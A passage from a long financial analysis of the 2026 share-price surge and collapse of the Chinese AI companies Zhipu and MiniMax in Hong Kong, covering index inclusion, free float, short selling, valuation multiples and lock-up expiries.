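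The two stocks' actual combined starting weight was 0.89%. To reach 5% to 7% without outperforming the rest of the index, they would need roughly six to eight times as many tradable shares, which would make about 30% to 40% of each company tradable. That could only happen after the lock-ups ended.

Morgan Stanley also seems to have used a lower estimate than CICC of the money tracking the index, since US$1.25 billion is 5% of US$25 billion. With US$25 billion tracking the index and the actual weights, index funds would have bought only about US$220 million of the two stocks.

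On 22 May the shares jumped after Bloomberg reported that the two companies were leading candidates to join the index. *China AI majors Zhipu, Minimax surge* (2026) gives the gains during trading. Morgan Stanley had forecast the inclusion weeks earlier, so a jump of that size was more likely a response to the dates and large estimates of buying from mainland China in Bloomberg's report. The decision came that evening, and The Standard's *Hang Seng Index constituents to increase by three* lists the companies that joined and left.

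### The money from mainland China

Most mainland investors can buy Hong Kong shares only through Stock Connect, a trading link that covers a list of eligible companies. Joining the much broader Hang Seng Composite Index would put Zhipu on that list. The index company also added Zhipu and MiniMax to the Composite on 22 May, and Zhipu became eligible on 8 June.

The three sets of estimates are easy to mix up:

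| Estimate | Buyers | Zhipu | MiniMax | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, April | Index funds, eventually | | | US$1.25–1.75 billion |
| CICC, late May | Index funds, on entry | US$280 million | US$190 million | US$470 million |
| Bloomberg, 22 May | Mainland investors, through Stock Connect | HK$51–92 billion | up to HK$47 billion | up to HK$139 billion |

At the top of the range, Bloomberg's figures come to almost US$18 billion, nearly 40 times CICC's estimate for index funds. But nobody had to spend this money. Most mainland investors who use Stock Connect choose what to buy and can decide that a share is too expensive, so 虎嗅网 was wrong to describe the money as passive. Bloomberg's figures are guesses about how much millions of people would want to buy, while CICC's are calculations whose main uncertainty is how much money tracks the index.

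Mainland purchases through Stock Connect cannot have caused any of the rally, because Zhipu joined the link ten days after its record price and MiniMax was not eligible at any time in the spring. At most, other investors may have bought early in the hope of selling to mainland buyers later.

### Why MiniMax had to wait longer

MiniMax's extra-vote shares caused the delay. Hong Kong has allowed companies with such shares to list since 2018, but the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges at first kept them out of Stock Connect, arguing that mainland investors were not used to unequal voting rights. In 2019 the exchanges agreed to admit these companies on stricter conditions. A company must have been listed for six months plus 20 trading days. Over roughly the previous six months, its market value must have averaged at least HK$20 billion and its total trading must have reached at least HK$6 billion.

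MiniMax easily passed the size tests, with about HK$1.6 billion of its shares traded on 28 May alone. But it had to wait six months from its listing, until 9 July, and then another 20 trading days, until about 6 August. This fits Bloomberg's report that MiniMax could qualify by August. Zhipu could join as soon as it entered the Composite because its H shares carry equal votes.

### How few shares could trade

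Founders and early backers could not sell yet, so only shares from the offerings could trade. Including the underwriters' options, that was 43.0 million shares at Zhipu and probably 33.6 million at MiniMax.

At MiniMax, the cornerstone investors' lock-up left about 17 million of these shares for everyone else. The table assumes that Zhipu's cornerstone investors took the same proportion of the original offering as MiniMax's did. Zhipu's true free float may have been smaller than the table implies, because its index weight was only about one and a half times MiniMax's.

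| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 445.8 million | 313.6 million |
| Sold in the offering, with options | 43.0 million | 33.6 million |
| Held by cornerstone investors | about 21 million (assumed) | 16.5 million |
| Free float | about 22 million | about 17 million |
| Free float as a share of the company | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Value of the free float at the 29 May close | HK$35 billion | HK$14 billion |
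| Index funds' purchases (CICC) | HK$2.2 billion | HK$1.5 billion |
| Mainland investors' purchases (Bloomberg) | HK$51–92 billion | up to HK$47 billion |

Index funds needed to buy about 6% of Zhipu's free float and 10% of MiniMax's. Because the funds would hold on to these shares, their buying made a small float slightly smaller.

The estimates of mainland purchases come to as much as 2.6 times the value of Zhipu's free shares and more than three times the value of MiniMax's. Even if every cornerstone investor had been free to sell, the two offerings would have supplied only HK$97 billion of shares, against estimated purchases of up to HK$139 billion. Mainland investors could not have spent that much before more shares came onto the market, unless the price had risen enormously. The estimates make sense only as holdings built up over a long period, but an investor reading them on 22 May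 could easily have concluded that many buyers were about to compete for very few shares.

### How a small order can move a large company

Suppose Zhipu's shares last traded at HK$1,600, and holders are offering 10,000 shares at that price and another 10,000 at every HK$10 step above it. A buyer who wants 60,000 shares has to buy every share offered up to HK$1,650, for a total of HK$97.5 million. The share price is now 3% higher, which adds HK$22 billion to Zhipu's market value. If holders had offered ten times as many shares at each step, the buyer would have got all 60,000 at HK$1,600 and the price would not have moved.

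Real trading is less mechanical, since a higher price brings out new sellers. But the amounts traded were small compared with the valuations. Investors traded about HK$2.5 billion of Zhipu shares on 28 May, or 1.5 million shares, as calculated from short-selling data in CICC's report. Those trades involved only 0.3% of the company but set the price that valued it at HK$721 billion.

The free shares were changing hands fast enough for Zhipu's entire estimated float to turn over in about three weeks. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax were scarce but not hard to trade, and their normal daily turnover was at least four times that of Kingdee or Kingsoft.

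A small float can also keep a price high for months. Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong model this in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006). In their model, investors disagree about what a share is worth and pessimists cannot bet against it, so the price depends on the optimists. For example, 20 investors might each be able to hold a million shares. The keenest would pay up to HK$2,000 a share, the next HK$1,950, and so on in steps of HK$50. If only 5 million shares are available, the five keenest investors can hold them all, and the price can be as high as HK$1,800. With 15 million shares, the price has to fall to HK$1,300 to bring in the fifteenth investor, even though nothing about the company has changed.

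In the model, investors may pay more than they think a share is worth because they hope to sell it to someone more optimistic. The model also predicts that prices fall when lock-ups end, even though everyone knows the date in advance. This reasonably describes the risk Zhipu and MiniMax shareholders faced as the July lock-up expiries approached. It does not prove that the spring prices were too high, since the optimists could have been right about the companies.

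### Why it was hard to bet against the shares

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later to return to the lender. Locked-up shares generally can't be borrowed, so short sellers had to find lenders among the holders of the free float. Borrowing tends to cost more when shares are scarce, and a lender who wants the shares back can force the short seller to buy at a bad moment.

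On 28 May, short selling made up 10.9% of trading in Zhipu and 3.0% in MiniMax, compared with about 45% in Kingdee and Kingsoft. Shorting Zhipu and MiniMax was probably less difficult than this gap suggests, because some traders may have shorted Kingdee and Kingsoft to profit from the coming index-fund sales.

Short selling was possible. On 24 April investors sold more than 900,000 MiniMax shares short, worth HK$715 million, or about 5% of the free float. By 28 April daily short sales had dropped to HK$145 million, and MiniMax's shares rose 6.3% the next day. GMT Eight took this as a sign that pessimists were retreating. But the daily figure includes only new short sales, so it can fall while the total number of borrowed shares keeps growing. GMT Eight also reported that Citi had just started covering MiniMax with a Buy rating and a target price of HK$1,330, which could have helped the shares.

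The risk of loss was probably the bigger deterrent to short selling. Someone who sold Zhipu short at the HK$800 close on 28 April had lost HK$818 a share a month later, more than the sale price. Even a short seller who was right about the company's value could run out of money before the price fell.

### Half an hour on 29 May

Zhipu's record day shows how unstable such a market can be. The shares rose as much as 23.2%, briefly making Zhipu worth more than the phone maker Xiaomi. From about 2.30 p.m. the price fell to HK$1,500 within half an hour, then recovered slightly to close down 1.4%. The gap between the day's highest and lowest prices was 30.5% of the previous close.

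The drop from HK$1,993 to HK$1,500 took about HK$220 billion off Zhipu's market value, roughly six times what the whole free float was worth at the close. Sellers only had to be a little more eager than buyers for half an hour to cause this loss; investors did not withdraw HK$220 billion.

Besides the fading excitement about Anthropic's fundraising, 虎嗅网 blamed profit-taking, the approaching end of the lock-ups and index news that was already priced in. All of these may have played a part, but none was new that afternoon. Investors had known about the index decision for a week and about the lock-ups since January, yet some still paid nearly HK$2,000 a share. A shortage of buyers at that price, in a market with few tradable shares, explains the speed of the reversal better than any of the news.

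### Does joining an index raise a share price for good?

Economists have studied this question mostly with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* (1986), Andrei Shleifer found that shares joining the index rose by nearly 3% when their addition was announced and kept the gain for at least ten days. Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel studied much the same events in *Price and Volume Effects Associated with Changes in the S&P 500 List* (1986) and found a gain of just over 3% that almost disappeared within two weeks, which suggests that index funds pushed the price up only while they were buying.

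In *The Price Response to S&P 500 Index Additions and Deletions* (2004), Honghui Chen, Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal found that shares that joined the index kept their gains, while shares that left recovered their losses. They argued that more investors get to know a company when it joins and do not forget it when it leaves. This explanation hardly applies to Zhipu and MiniMax, which were among the most talked-about shares in Hong Kong long before June.

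The effect has also become much smaller. In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon estimate that joining the S&P 500 raised a stock's price by an average of 7.4% in the 1990s and less than 1% in the 2010s, even though index funds had grown enormously. One likely reason is that traders now predict index changes, buy the shares early and sell them to the funds when the funds need them.

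Large American companies have far more tradable shares than Zhipu or MiniMax, so the effect of index inclusion could well have been bigger in Hong Kong. But even the 7.4% effect of the 1990s is much smaller than a 26% one-day jump, and Morgan Stanley had published its forecast in April, so traders had plenty of time to buy early.

The prices around 8 June show no lasting gain. Wu reports that day's closing prices and daily changes, which together give the 5 June closes, and Caixin reports the price for 12 June.

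| Close (2026) | Zhipu, HK$ | MiniMax, HK$ |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 1,595 | about 840 |
| 5 June | about 1,297 | about 552 |
| 8 June | 1,314 | 506 |
| 12 June | 1,097 | |

In the week before index funds had to buy, Zhipu fell 19% and MiniMax 34%. Traders who had bought early may already have been selling, but that alone would not explain such large falls. The approaching lock-up expiries are an obvious possible cause. Funds that bought Zhipu at the close on 5 June paid about 11 times the issue price and had lost 15% a week later.

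Markets across Asia fell on the companies' first day in the index, after strong American jobs figures made interest-rate cuts less likely. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 2.7% and MiniMax fell 8.4%, while Zhipu rose 1.3%. Hong Hao, chief investment officer at Lotus Asset Management, had argued that Zhipu's greater market value could bring it a higher index weight and a stronger performance. But the difference in weight was small, and index funds were buying shares in both companies.

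Mainland investors could buy Zhipu, but not MiniMax, through Stock Connect from that morning. The contrast between the two stocks suggests that access to mainland money mattered more than index membership. The evidence is weak, because it covers a single day and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 model at about the same time. Any support from mainland buyers was also brief, since Zhipu's shares fell 17% over the next four trading days.

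## Were the valuations defensible?

At the close on 29 May, Zhipu was worth about 850 times its 2025 revenue and MiniMax about 425 times. Zhipu's price was easier to defend as a forecast of sales than of profit. Its sales grew even faster than optimists expected, but its margins were thin, and it needed billions of dollars of new capital to keep growing.

### The multiples on 29 May

For Zhipu, the calculation needs a yuan exchange rate. Zhipu's half-year filing converts HK$31.41 billion from a July share sale into RMB27.23 billion, or RMB0.867 per Hong Kong dollar.

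- 445.8 million shares × HK$1,595 = HK$711.1 billion
- HK$711.1 billion × 0.867 = RMB616.5 billion
- RMB616.5 billion ÷ RMB724.3 million = 851 times 2025 revenue
- HK$711.1 billion ÷ 7.83 = $90.8 billion
- $90.8 billion ÷ $250 million = 363 times March ARR

MiniMax reports in dollars:

- 313.6 million shares × HK$840 = HK$263.5 billion
- HK$263.5 billion ÷ 7.83 = $33.6 billion
- $33.6 billion ÷ $79.0 million = 425 times 2025 revenue
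- $33.6 billion ÷ $300 million = 112 times late-May ARR

An exchange rate of RMB0.91 would raise Zhipu's revenue multiple to about 890, so small differences between published figures mean little. The time of day at which the share price is taken matters more. Lee's *From scarcity to execution* put Zhipu at more than 1,000 times sales, which is correct for that day's intraday high.

The ARR multiples make Zhipu look more expensive relative to MiniMax than it was, because Zhipu's ARR figure was two months old. Zhipu's half-year accounts allow a rough correction. Its cloud business took in RMB825 million from January to June. If about RMB240 million of that came in the first quarter, as the ARR figures for those months suggest, the second quarter averaged RMB195 million a month, an annual rate of about $345 million. On that basis, Zhipu's multiple was about 260.

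MiniMax's multiple may also have been lower. The research firm Sacra estimates that the company's ARR had already reached $400 million in April, which would cut the multiple to 84.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Xiaomi

OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious comparisons, since both sell language models and lost money while growing. Their valuations and ARR in the table come from 虎嗅网.

| | Value | ARR | Value ÷ ARR |
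|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 29 May | $90.8 billion | $250 million | 363 |
| MiniMax, 29 May | $33.6 billion | over $300 million | under 112 |
| OpenAI, latest funding round | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, May funding round | $965 billion | $44 billion | 22 |

OpenAI's multiple is probably too high, because it uses a $25 billion ARR figure from about April. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI's monthly revenue grew by more than half in the first five months of the year and that Anthropic's ARR was about 35% higher than OpenAI's. That puts OpenAI's ARR closer to $33 billion and its multiple at 26.

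The values also come from different kinds of market. A few large investors negotiated the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and could study the companies' private accounts first. Zhipu's price came from daily trading in a very small free float. Private valuations can also jump. Anthropic's was $380 billion in February, according to Gordon, and reached about two and a half times that three months later.

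Zhipu deserved a higher multiple than Anthropic if it was going to grow faster, and at first it grew faster. 36Kr's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026) calculates that Zhipu's ARR went from $100 million to $1 billion in 5 months, while Anthropic's took 15. But growing from $100 million is much easier than growing from $44 billion, and a multiple 16 times Anthropic's is a lot to pay for faster growth. Zhipu had to multiply its ARR by 16, with its valuation unchanged, to bring its multiple down to Anthropic's.

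Zhipu's price was far from that of an ordinary technology company such as Xiaomi. On 29 May, Zhipu was briefly worth more than Xiaomi, at about HK$889 billion (RMB771 billion), so Xiaomi was worth at most 2.1 times its 2024 revenue of RMB366 billion. Xiaomi was profitable, but it earns most of its revenue from hardware, which is expensive to produce. A software company with the same revenue would normally be worth more.

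Alibaba is a better match in one way, because it develops language models and rents out computing power. But those businesses are a small part of a company that earns most of its money from online shopping, and they have no share price of their own from which to value them. Alibaba's revenue in the year to March 2025 was RMB996 billion. At Zhipu's multiple, it would be worth about $125 trillion, roughly the annual output of the whole world. Only a company with very little revenue can have a multiple of 850, and it can keep its value only if that revenue grows enormously.

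Alibaba's capital expenditure is the more useful comparison. Gordon reports that it was RMB123 billion in 2025, about 170 times Zhipu's revenue. Zhipu's investors were betting that the company could stay competitive with a rival that could spend that much.

### How much would Zhipu have to grow?

At a market value of $90.8 billion, Zhipu would need annual revenue of $4.54 billion, about 18 times its March ARR, to be valued at 20 times revenue, a little less than Anthropic's multiple. If its market value stayed the same and its revenue grew at a steady annual rate *g*, reaching that level would take log(18.2) ÷ log(1 + *g*) years.

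But if market value stays unchanged, shareholders earn nothing, and if Zhipu sells new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the same company. If the number of shares grows by 5% a year and Zhipu spends the money it raises, market value has to rise by 5% a year just to keep the share price level, and by 15.5% a year to give shareholders a 10% annual return.

| Revenue growth a year | Market value unchanged | Share price unchanged, 5% more shares a year | Share price up 10% a year, 5% more shares a year |
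|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 years | 8.1 years | 11.1 years |
| 100% | 4.2 years | 4.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 200% | 2.6 years | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |

New shares matter much more when growth is slow, because the share count keeps rising for longer.

虎嗅网 made a similar calculation in late June, when Zhipu was worth more than HK$1 trillion, about 500 times its March ARR. It estimated that if revenue doubled every year, Zhipu might need five years to reach OpenAI's multiple and six to reach Anthropic's. That is too pessimistic, because a multiple that starts at 500 and halves every year falls to 30 in 4.1 years and to 20 in 4.6.

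MiniMax needed less growth than Zhipu to justify its valuation. At 20 times revenue, its value on 29 May required annual revenue of $1.68 billion, 5.6 times its latest ARR. It would reach that in two and a half years if revenue doubled annually. MiniMax's shares had nonetheless fallen 53% to HK$396 by 12 June, according to Lee, while Zhipu's had fallen 31% from their 29 May close.

The assumption of 20 times revenue is generous. Zhipu's cloud gross margin in the first half was 24.6%. At that margin, $4.54 billion of revenue leaves $1.1 billion of gross profit, so a value of $90.8 billion would be 81 times gross profit, before any spending on research. To be worth both 20 times revenue and 25 times profit, a company has to keep 80% of its revenue as profit, which hardly any company does. A buyer who expects Zhipu to trade at 20 times revenue in 2030 therefore also expects several more years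 of fast growth after 2030, much better margins, or both.

### The case for the price

The best argument for Zhipu's valuation was its growth, and the evidence for it became stronger after May. An investor quoted by 36Kr had expected Zhipu's ARR to reach $1–1.5 billion only at the end of 2026, but it reached $1 billion in July. By the first half of September, ARR was $1.8 billion across all of Zhipu's businesses, and the company had raised its year-end forecast from $2.4 billion to $3 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's report of an analysts' meeting.

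From $3 billion, Zhipu would need to grow only 51% to reach the $4.54 billion in the calculation above. In the spring, that looked likely to take until the end of the decade, but it could now happen in 2027. However, Wallstreetcn notes that management's $3 billion forecast is for annualised orders, and recognised revenue may be lower.

Zhipu also had more demand than it could serve. A shortage of computing power had forced it to limit the GLM Coding Plan to 500 new subscriptions a day. When it lifted the limit in late July and early August, sales rose more than 15-fold. The spring's revenue therefore understated what customers were willing to buy, which is a good reason to pay a higher multiple of that revenue.

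The scarcity of similar shares is a weaker argument. Scarcity explains why people paid so much, but it doesn't increase Zhipu's future earnings. It is also temporary. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied to list in the United States in June. 可 and 陈 quote Shen Meng, a director at the investment firm Chanson Capital, who thought foreign shareholders might sell Chinese AI shares to buy into large American offerings.

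A third argument, correct in principle, is that a small chance of enormous success can justify a high price. Suppose that in five years Zhipu will be worth either $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May, or $10 billion. To expect a return of 10% a year, a buyer on 29 May would need the average outcome to be $146 billion, which requires a 14% chance of success. If Zhipu issues 5% more shares every year, the required chance rises to about 18%.

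Those odds are high for a company with so much less money and computing power than Anthropic, though not ridiculous given how fast Zhipu was growing. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were competing for the same prize, and they cannot all have a good chance of winning it.

Even pessimists put a high value on Zhipu. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye recommended betting against the shares in June and estimated their fair value at HK$407 (Miller, 2026, *Is Zhipu's Soaring Stock Price a Sign of a Bubble?*). That was about 70% below the market price but still implied a value of $23 billion for the company, or 93 times its March ARR.

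### The case against

In late February, Mak's *China's AI labs careen towards EV-style crunch* compared the two companies to Chinese electric-car makers such as Nio, whose shares soared before price wars and growing losses brought them down. Zhipu and MiniMax were then worth $63 billion together, about half their combined value on 29 May.

The evidence on prices is mixed. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices by the end of August. Zhipu's average API price had nevertheless doubled since January, which one would not expect from Mak's comparison. But customers were also getting more for their money. Zhipu's filing cites measurements by Artificial Analysis showing that a typical task cost about $0.20 on each of six versions of the GLM model, while Artificial Analysis's score for the models'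 ability rose from 32 to 60.

Zhipu could charge more per token because its models were improving, and it has to keep improving them to keep the price up. Its older models lose value quickly. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, costs a tenth as much as June's GLM-5.2 and, by Zhipu's account, outperforms it.

Customers can also switch easily. Most models have similar APIs, and developers on OpenRouter can change models without changing supplier. Competitors can also catch up with Zhipu, as it did with Anthropic. Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at coding, only 204 days after Opus 4.5 came out, according to Wallstreetcn.

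Another problem for Zhipu is that anyone can download many of its models. After it released GLM-5.2, it could handle only about 10% of the calls to the model, and other companies running their own copies handled most of the rest. This is evidence of strong demand for GLM, but the revenue from most of that demand went to other companies. Zhipu has since required cloud companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to get a licence for its most advanced models, and it expected to start receiving a share of their income in October.

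The published figures are weak evidence of customer loyalty. Zhipu reported that its paying daily users had grown by 603% since January, but a company can grow that fast while losing many of its earlier users. An investor would need to know how much January's customers were spending in August. The average for the ten largest customers suggests that some were spending far more, though large customers are also the most able to run a downloaded model themselves.

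Chip restrictions threatened to slow growth and raise costs. American export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, so, as Gordon describes, they use Chinese chips, rent data centres abroad or buy American hardware through unofficial channels. In April, Chinese chips were still far behind in performance and in the share of manufactured chips that were usable.

Zhipu made more progress with Chinese chips than a sceptic would have expected in May. By August it was running GLM-5.3-Flash on a cluster of more than 100,000 of them. It reported that their cost per token for coding was comparable to that of mainstream imported chips. Limited memory still made very long inputs difficult. Running a model also differs from training one, so this does not prove that Zhipu can train its next generation of models as cheaply as its American competitors.

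The restrictions have also helped Zhipu. In mid-June, Anthropic stopped offering its best models outside the United States, and Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to everyone the same day. Investors who bought shares on 29 May could not have counted on this.

Computing power was expensive wherever it came from. Zhipu raised $4 billion in July and another $5 billion in shares and debt in September. It estimated that the September funds would pay for about RMB30 billion of computing, enough for nearly 100,000 chips, with 40% going to research and 60% to serving customers. Spread over five years, that is RMB6 billion a year before electricity and staff. Zhipu can afford this if its $3 billion ARR forecast (about RMB20 billion) turns into revenue, but the cost of the chips won't fall if growth stalls.

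The companies' losses were the least surprising objection to their valuations, since investors already knew about them. The losses also shrank relative to revenue. Zhipu's adjusted loss fell from RMB4.39 per yuan of revenue in 2025 to RMB2.06 in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from $3.18 per dollar of revenue to $2.51. But both companies' total losses grew, so they depended on investors to provide more money.

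The evidence supports the optimists on revenue and the sceptics on price. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$740 on 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). Excluding any shares issued that month, the company was worth about $44 billion, or 24 times its latest ARR. An investor who bought at the close on 29 May had lost 54% by then, even if they had correctly predicted that ARR would reach $1.8 billion by September. Growth that was expected to take years came within months, but the share price still fell because investors were no longer willing to pay as high a multiple of ARR.

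### Theories of speculative prices

Three theories of share prices that do not start from a company's likely profits are relevant to the rally, and they make different predictions.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices are closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A sensible competitor ignores personal taste and tries to guess what the others will choose, knowing that they are doing the same. In a share market that works this way, investors buy the shares they expect others to want.

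The theory predicts large reactions to simple, public signals, even when these add little information about profits. The jump on 13 May fits well, because investors could learn little about Zhipu's own sales from the coding ranking or Anthropic's fundraising. The jump on 22 May, on hopes of mainland buying, also fits well. The theory's weakness is that it does not predict which signal investors will settle on, so it can explain almost any jump afterwards.

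Reflexivity, a term the investor George Soros made popular, means that a share price can change the business it is supposed to measure. A high price lets a company raise money cheaply and buy computing power, which brings in revenue that seems to justify the price. For example, Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion in July by selling shares at HK$1,588 each, which increased the number of shares by only 4.4%. At January's issue price, the same amount would have required 270 million new shares, an increase of 61%. Zhipu began expanding its computing capacity after the sale and lifted the limit on Coding Plan subscriptions within weeks.

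A lower share price can also limit how much a company raises. MiniMax sold shares in the same week as Zhipu, at HK$268 each. It increased its share count by 11.4% and raised HK$9.5 billion, less than a third as much as Zhipu. Its lower price also threatened its second listing in mainland China, because one of the two routes open to it required a market value of RMB200 billion, according to 虎嗅网. MiniMax was worth about RMB228 billion on 29 May but had dropped below the threshold by late June.

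Reflexivity therefore predicts that small differences between two similar companies can grow into large ones, because the company with the stronger share price can raise more money to build its business. This convincingly explains what happened from July, but it explains less of the spring. Neither company sold new shares between February and the end of May, so high share prices could not yet have funded any growth. At most, investors may have expected that they would.

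The third theory treats a share as an option, a contract that gives its owner the chance of a large gain and limits the possible loss to the price paid. Uncertainty makes an option more valuable. If Zhipu's revenue is certain to double every year, it will be 16 times as large after four years. If it is equally likely to stay flat for all four years or to triple in each of them, it will be 41 times as large on average. The second case is much riskier, but an investor who can hold many such shares might reasonably pay more for a share in that case.

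On this view, a share should jump when the chance of a huge success rises, regardless of this year's loss. Zhipu's shares did so on 1 April, when good news about demand outweighed a larger loss than forecast. Under the same theory, the price can fall as uncertainty shrinks, even if the news is good, because extreme outcomes become less likely. This could explain part of the fall in Zhipu's multiple by September.

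But the owner of an ordinary option does not have to put in more money to keep it. Zhipu and MiniMax kept selling new shares to stay competitive, so existing shareholders had to buy some of them or accept a smaller stake. The option theory also does not easily explain the half-hour plunge on 29 May, because no news that afternoon changed Zhipu's chances of becoming a giant.

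## What happened to the shares after May?

On 4 December 2026, Zhipu's shares closed at about HK$360, down 77% from 29 May, and MiniMax's closed at about HK$155, down 82%. Both companies were worth far less than US$40 billion. MiniMax's shares fell for most of those six months, while Zhipu's market value climbed above HK$1 trillion in June before falling.

The market values below are based on 445.8 million Zhipu shares and 313.6 million MiniMax shares before both companies sold new shares in July, and about 466 million and 352 million afterward. "About" before a price means that the price was calculated from a percentage change or discount.

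| Date (2026) | Zhipu, HK$ | Zhipu, US$ billion | MiniMax, HK$ | MiniMax, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May, close | 1,595 | 90.8 | about 840 | 33.6 |
| 12 June, close | 1,097 | 62.5 | 396 | 15.9 |
| 15 June, close | about 1,450 | 82 | about 424 | 17 |
| 22 June, intraday high | 2,980 | 169.7 | | |
| 22 June, close | 2,410 | 137.2 | | |
| 8 July, close | about 1,825 | 104 | | |
| 9 July, close | | | 297.40 | 11.9 |
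| 17 September, close | 740 | 44.0 | | |
| 20 October, intraday | below 500 | below 30 | | |
| 25 November, close | | | 87.40 | 3.9 |
| 4 December, intraday high | about 420 | 25 | 195.80 | 8.8 |
| 4 December, close | about 360 | 21 | about 155 | 7.0 |

### M3 and GLM-5.2

MiniMax released its M3 model on 1 June. The shares opened higher that day but closed down 15.7%, according to 虎嗅网. M3 cost about twice as much as its predecessor, and a 50% price cut a week later returned it to roughly the old price. This disappointed anyone who hoped that MiniMax could raise prices as Zhipu had done. But the cut can explain only the later part of the fall, because the shares had already lost a third of their value by 5 June. They lost another 28% in the week to 12 June.

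Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that both shares fell by about half in two weeks. This is right for MiniMax, but it is roughly true of Zhipu only when measured from its intraday record. The Hang Seng Tech Index lost 8.4% over the month, so the wider market explains a small part of either fall. Large new listings may have drawn some money away. The broker SPDB International wrote about this on 4 June, and SpaceX went public on 12 June.

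Zhipu's shares recovered the loss within days. On Saturday 13 June, the company announced the full release of GLM-5.2, a model that can take in a million tokens at once, and promised to let anyone download it later that week. On Monday, the shares rose as much as 48%, to HK$1,620 (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*). They closed up 32%, and MiniMax's closed up 7% (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*).

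The release came just after American officials cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for some users outside the United States and for foreign nationals. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, says the restriction was brief and came a few days before the release, though other accounts date both to the same day. Even a brief cut-off gave foreign customers a reason to want a model that nobody could take away. GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper, at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

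MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so its shares should also have risen a lot if the restriction alone had caused the gains. Its much smaller rise suggests that GLM-5.2 mattered more, or that investors thought only Zhipu had a model good enough to win Anthropic's customers. JPMorgan also raised its target for Zhipu and downgraded MiniMax on the same day, so the difference may partly reflect those calls.

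Zhipu's shares peaked on Monday 22 June, rising as much as 42% to HK$2,980 before closing at HK$2,410, which made the company worth HK$1.07 trillion. Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) reports a closing gain of about 2,400% over the issue price, but that figure fits the intraday high. The closing price was nearly 21 times the issue price, a gain of 1,974%. The next day the shares fell more than 15%, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026).

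### The lock-up expiries

If a shortage of tradable shares held prices up in the spring, they should have fallen when the lock-ups ended, MiniMax's much further than Zhipu's. Holders subject to the lock-ups could first sell Zhipu shares on 8 July and MiniMax shares on 9 July.

Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, counts 25.68 million Zhipu shares, or 5.8% of the company, and 150 million MiniMax shares, or 48%. 虎嗅网 puts the MiniMax figure at about 141 million shares, or 44.85%.

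| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Free float before | about 17 million (3.9%) | about 17 million (5.5%) |
| Shares released | 25.7 million | 141–150 million |
| Free float after | about 43 million (9.6%) | 158–167 million (50–53%) |
| Change in free float | 2.5 times | 9 to 10 times |
| Share price on the first free day | up 13% | down 18% |

Zhipu's cornerstone investors turned out to hold more than the 21 million shares assumed for the spring, so its free float in May was closer to 17 million shares than 22 million. 虎嗅网 puts both companies' floats even lower, at under 3%.

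MiniMax closed at HK$297.40, below its first-day close in January, which fits the scarcity argument. Zhipu's 13% gain seems to contradict it, but investors knew the date in advance and could sell early. Zhipu lost a third of its value from 22 June to 7 July, including 14.6% on 6 July. Its market value had already dropped below HK$800 billion on 2 July, according to a headline in 第一财经's *智谱、MINIMAX双双涨超20%* (2026), and was HK$814 billion at the close on 8 July. So the 13% gain mostly reversed the losses of the previous few days. Some investors had probably sold because they feared a flood of shares, then bought back when it didn't come.

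The two companies differed in too many other ways for this to be conclusive. Zhipu's released shares belonged to 11 cornerstone investors, which had little reason to sell quickly because most were state-backed funds, according to 虎嗅网. MiniMax's holders included the venture capital firms Hillhouse, Sequoia and IDG. Venture funds have to return money to their own investors by a deadline, and these had bought so early that they could sell for several times what they paid even after the fall. Alibaba and the games company miHoYo also held MiniMax shares and had expressed confidence in MiniMax beforehand.

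The two companies also had different news. Zhipu had just reached $1 billion of ARR, while MiniMax had cut its main model's price. New Chinese rules on AI companions, due on 15 July, would ban virtual partners for minors and require ethical reviews. The rules threatened one of MiniMax's largest products, although most of its revenue came from abroad. Any of this could have made the two share prices diverge without a change in the free float.

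A fair test would need many companies. 虎嗅网 cites a comparison showing that between 2022 and 2025, Hong Kong technology shares fell by an average of about 4% in the three months after a lock-up ended and 7% in the six months after. Shares that had risen a lot after listing tended to fall further. This supports the scarcity argument to some extent, but the average effect is small compared with an 18% fall in a day.

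Zhipu's shares face a harder test on 8 January 2027, when holders of about 40% of the company will be free to sell. These holders include Meituan, Ant, Tencent, several venture capital firms and Zhipu's staff.

### New shares, convertible bonds and Kimi K3

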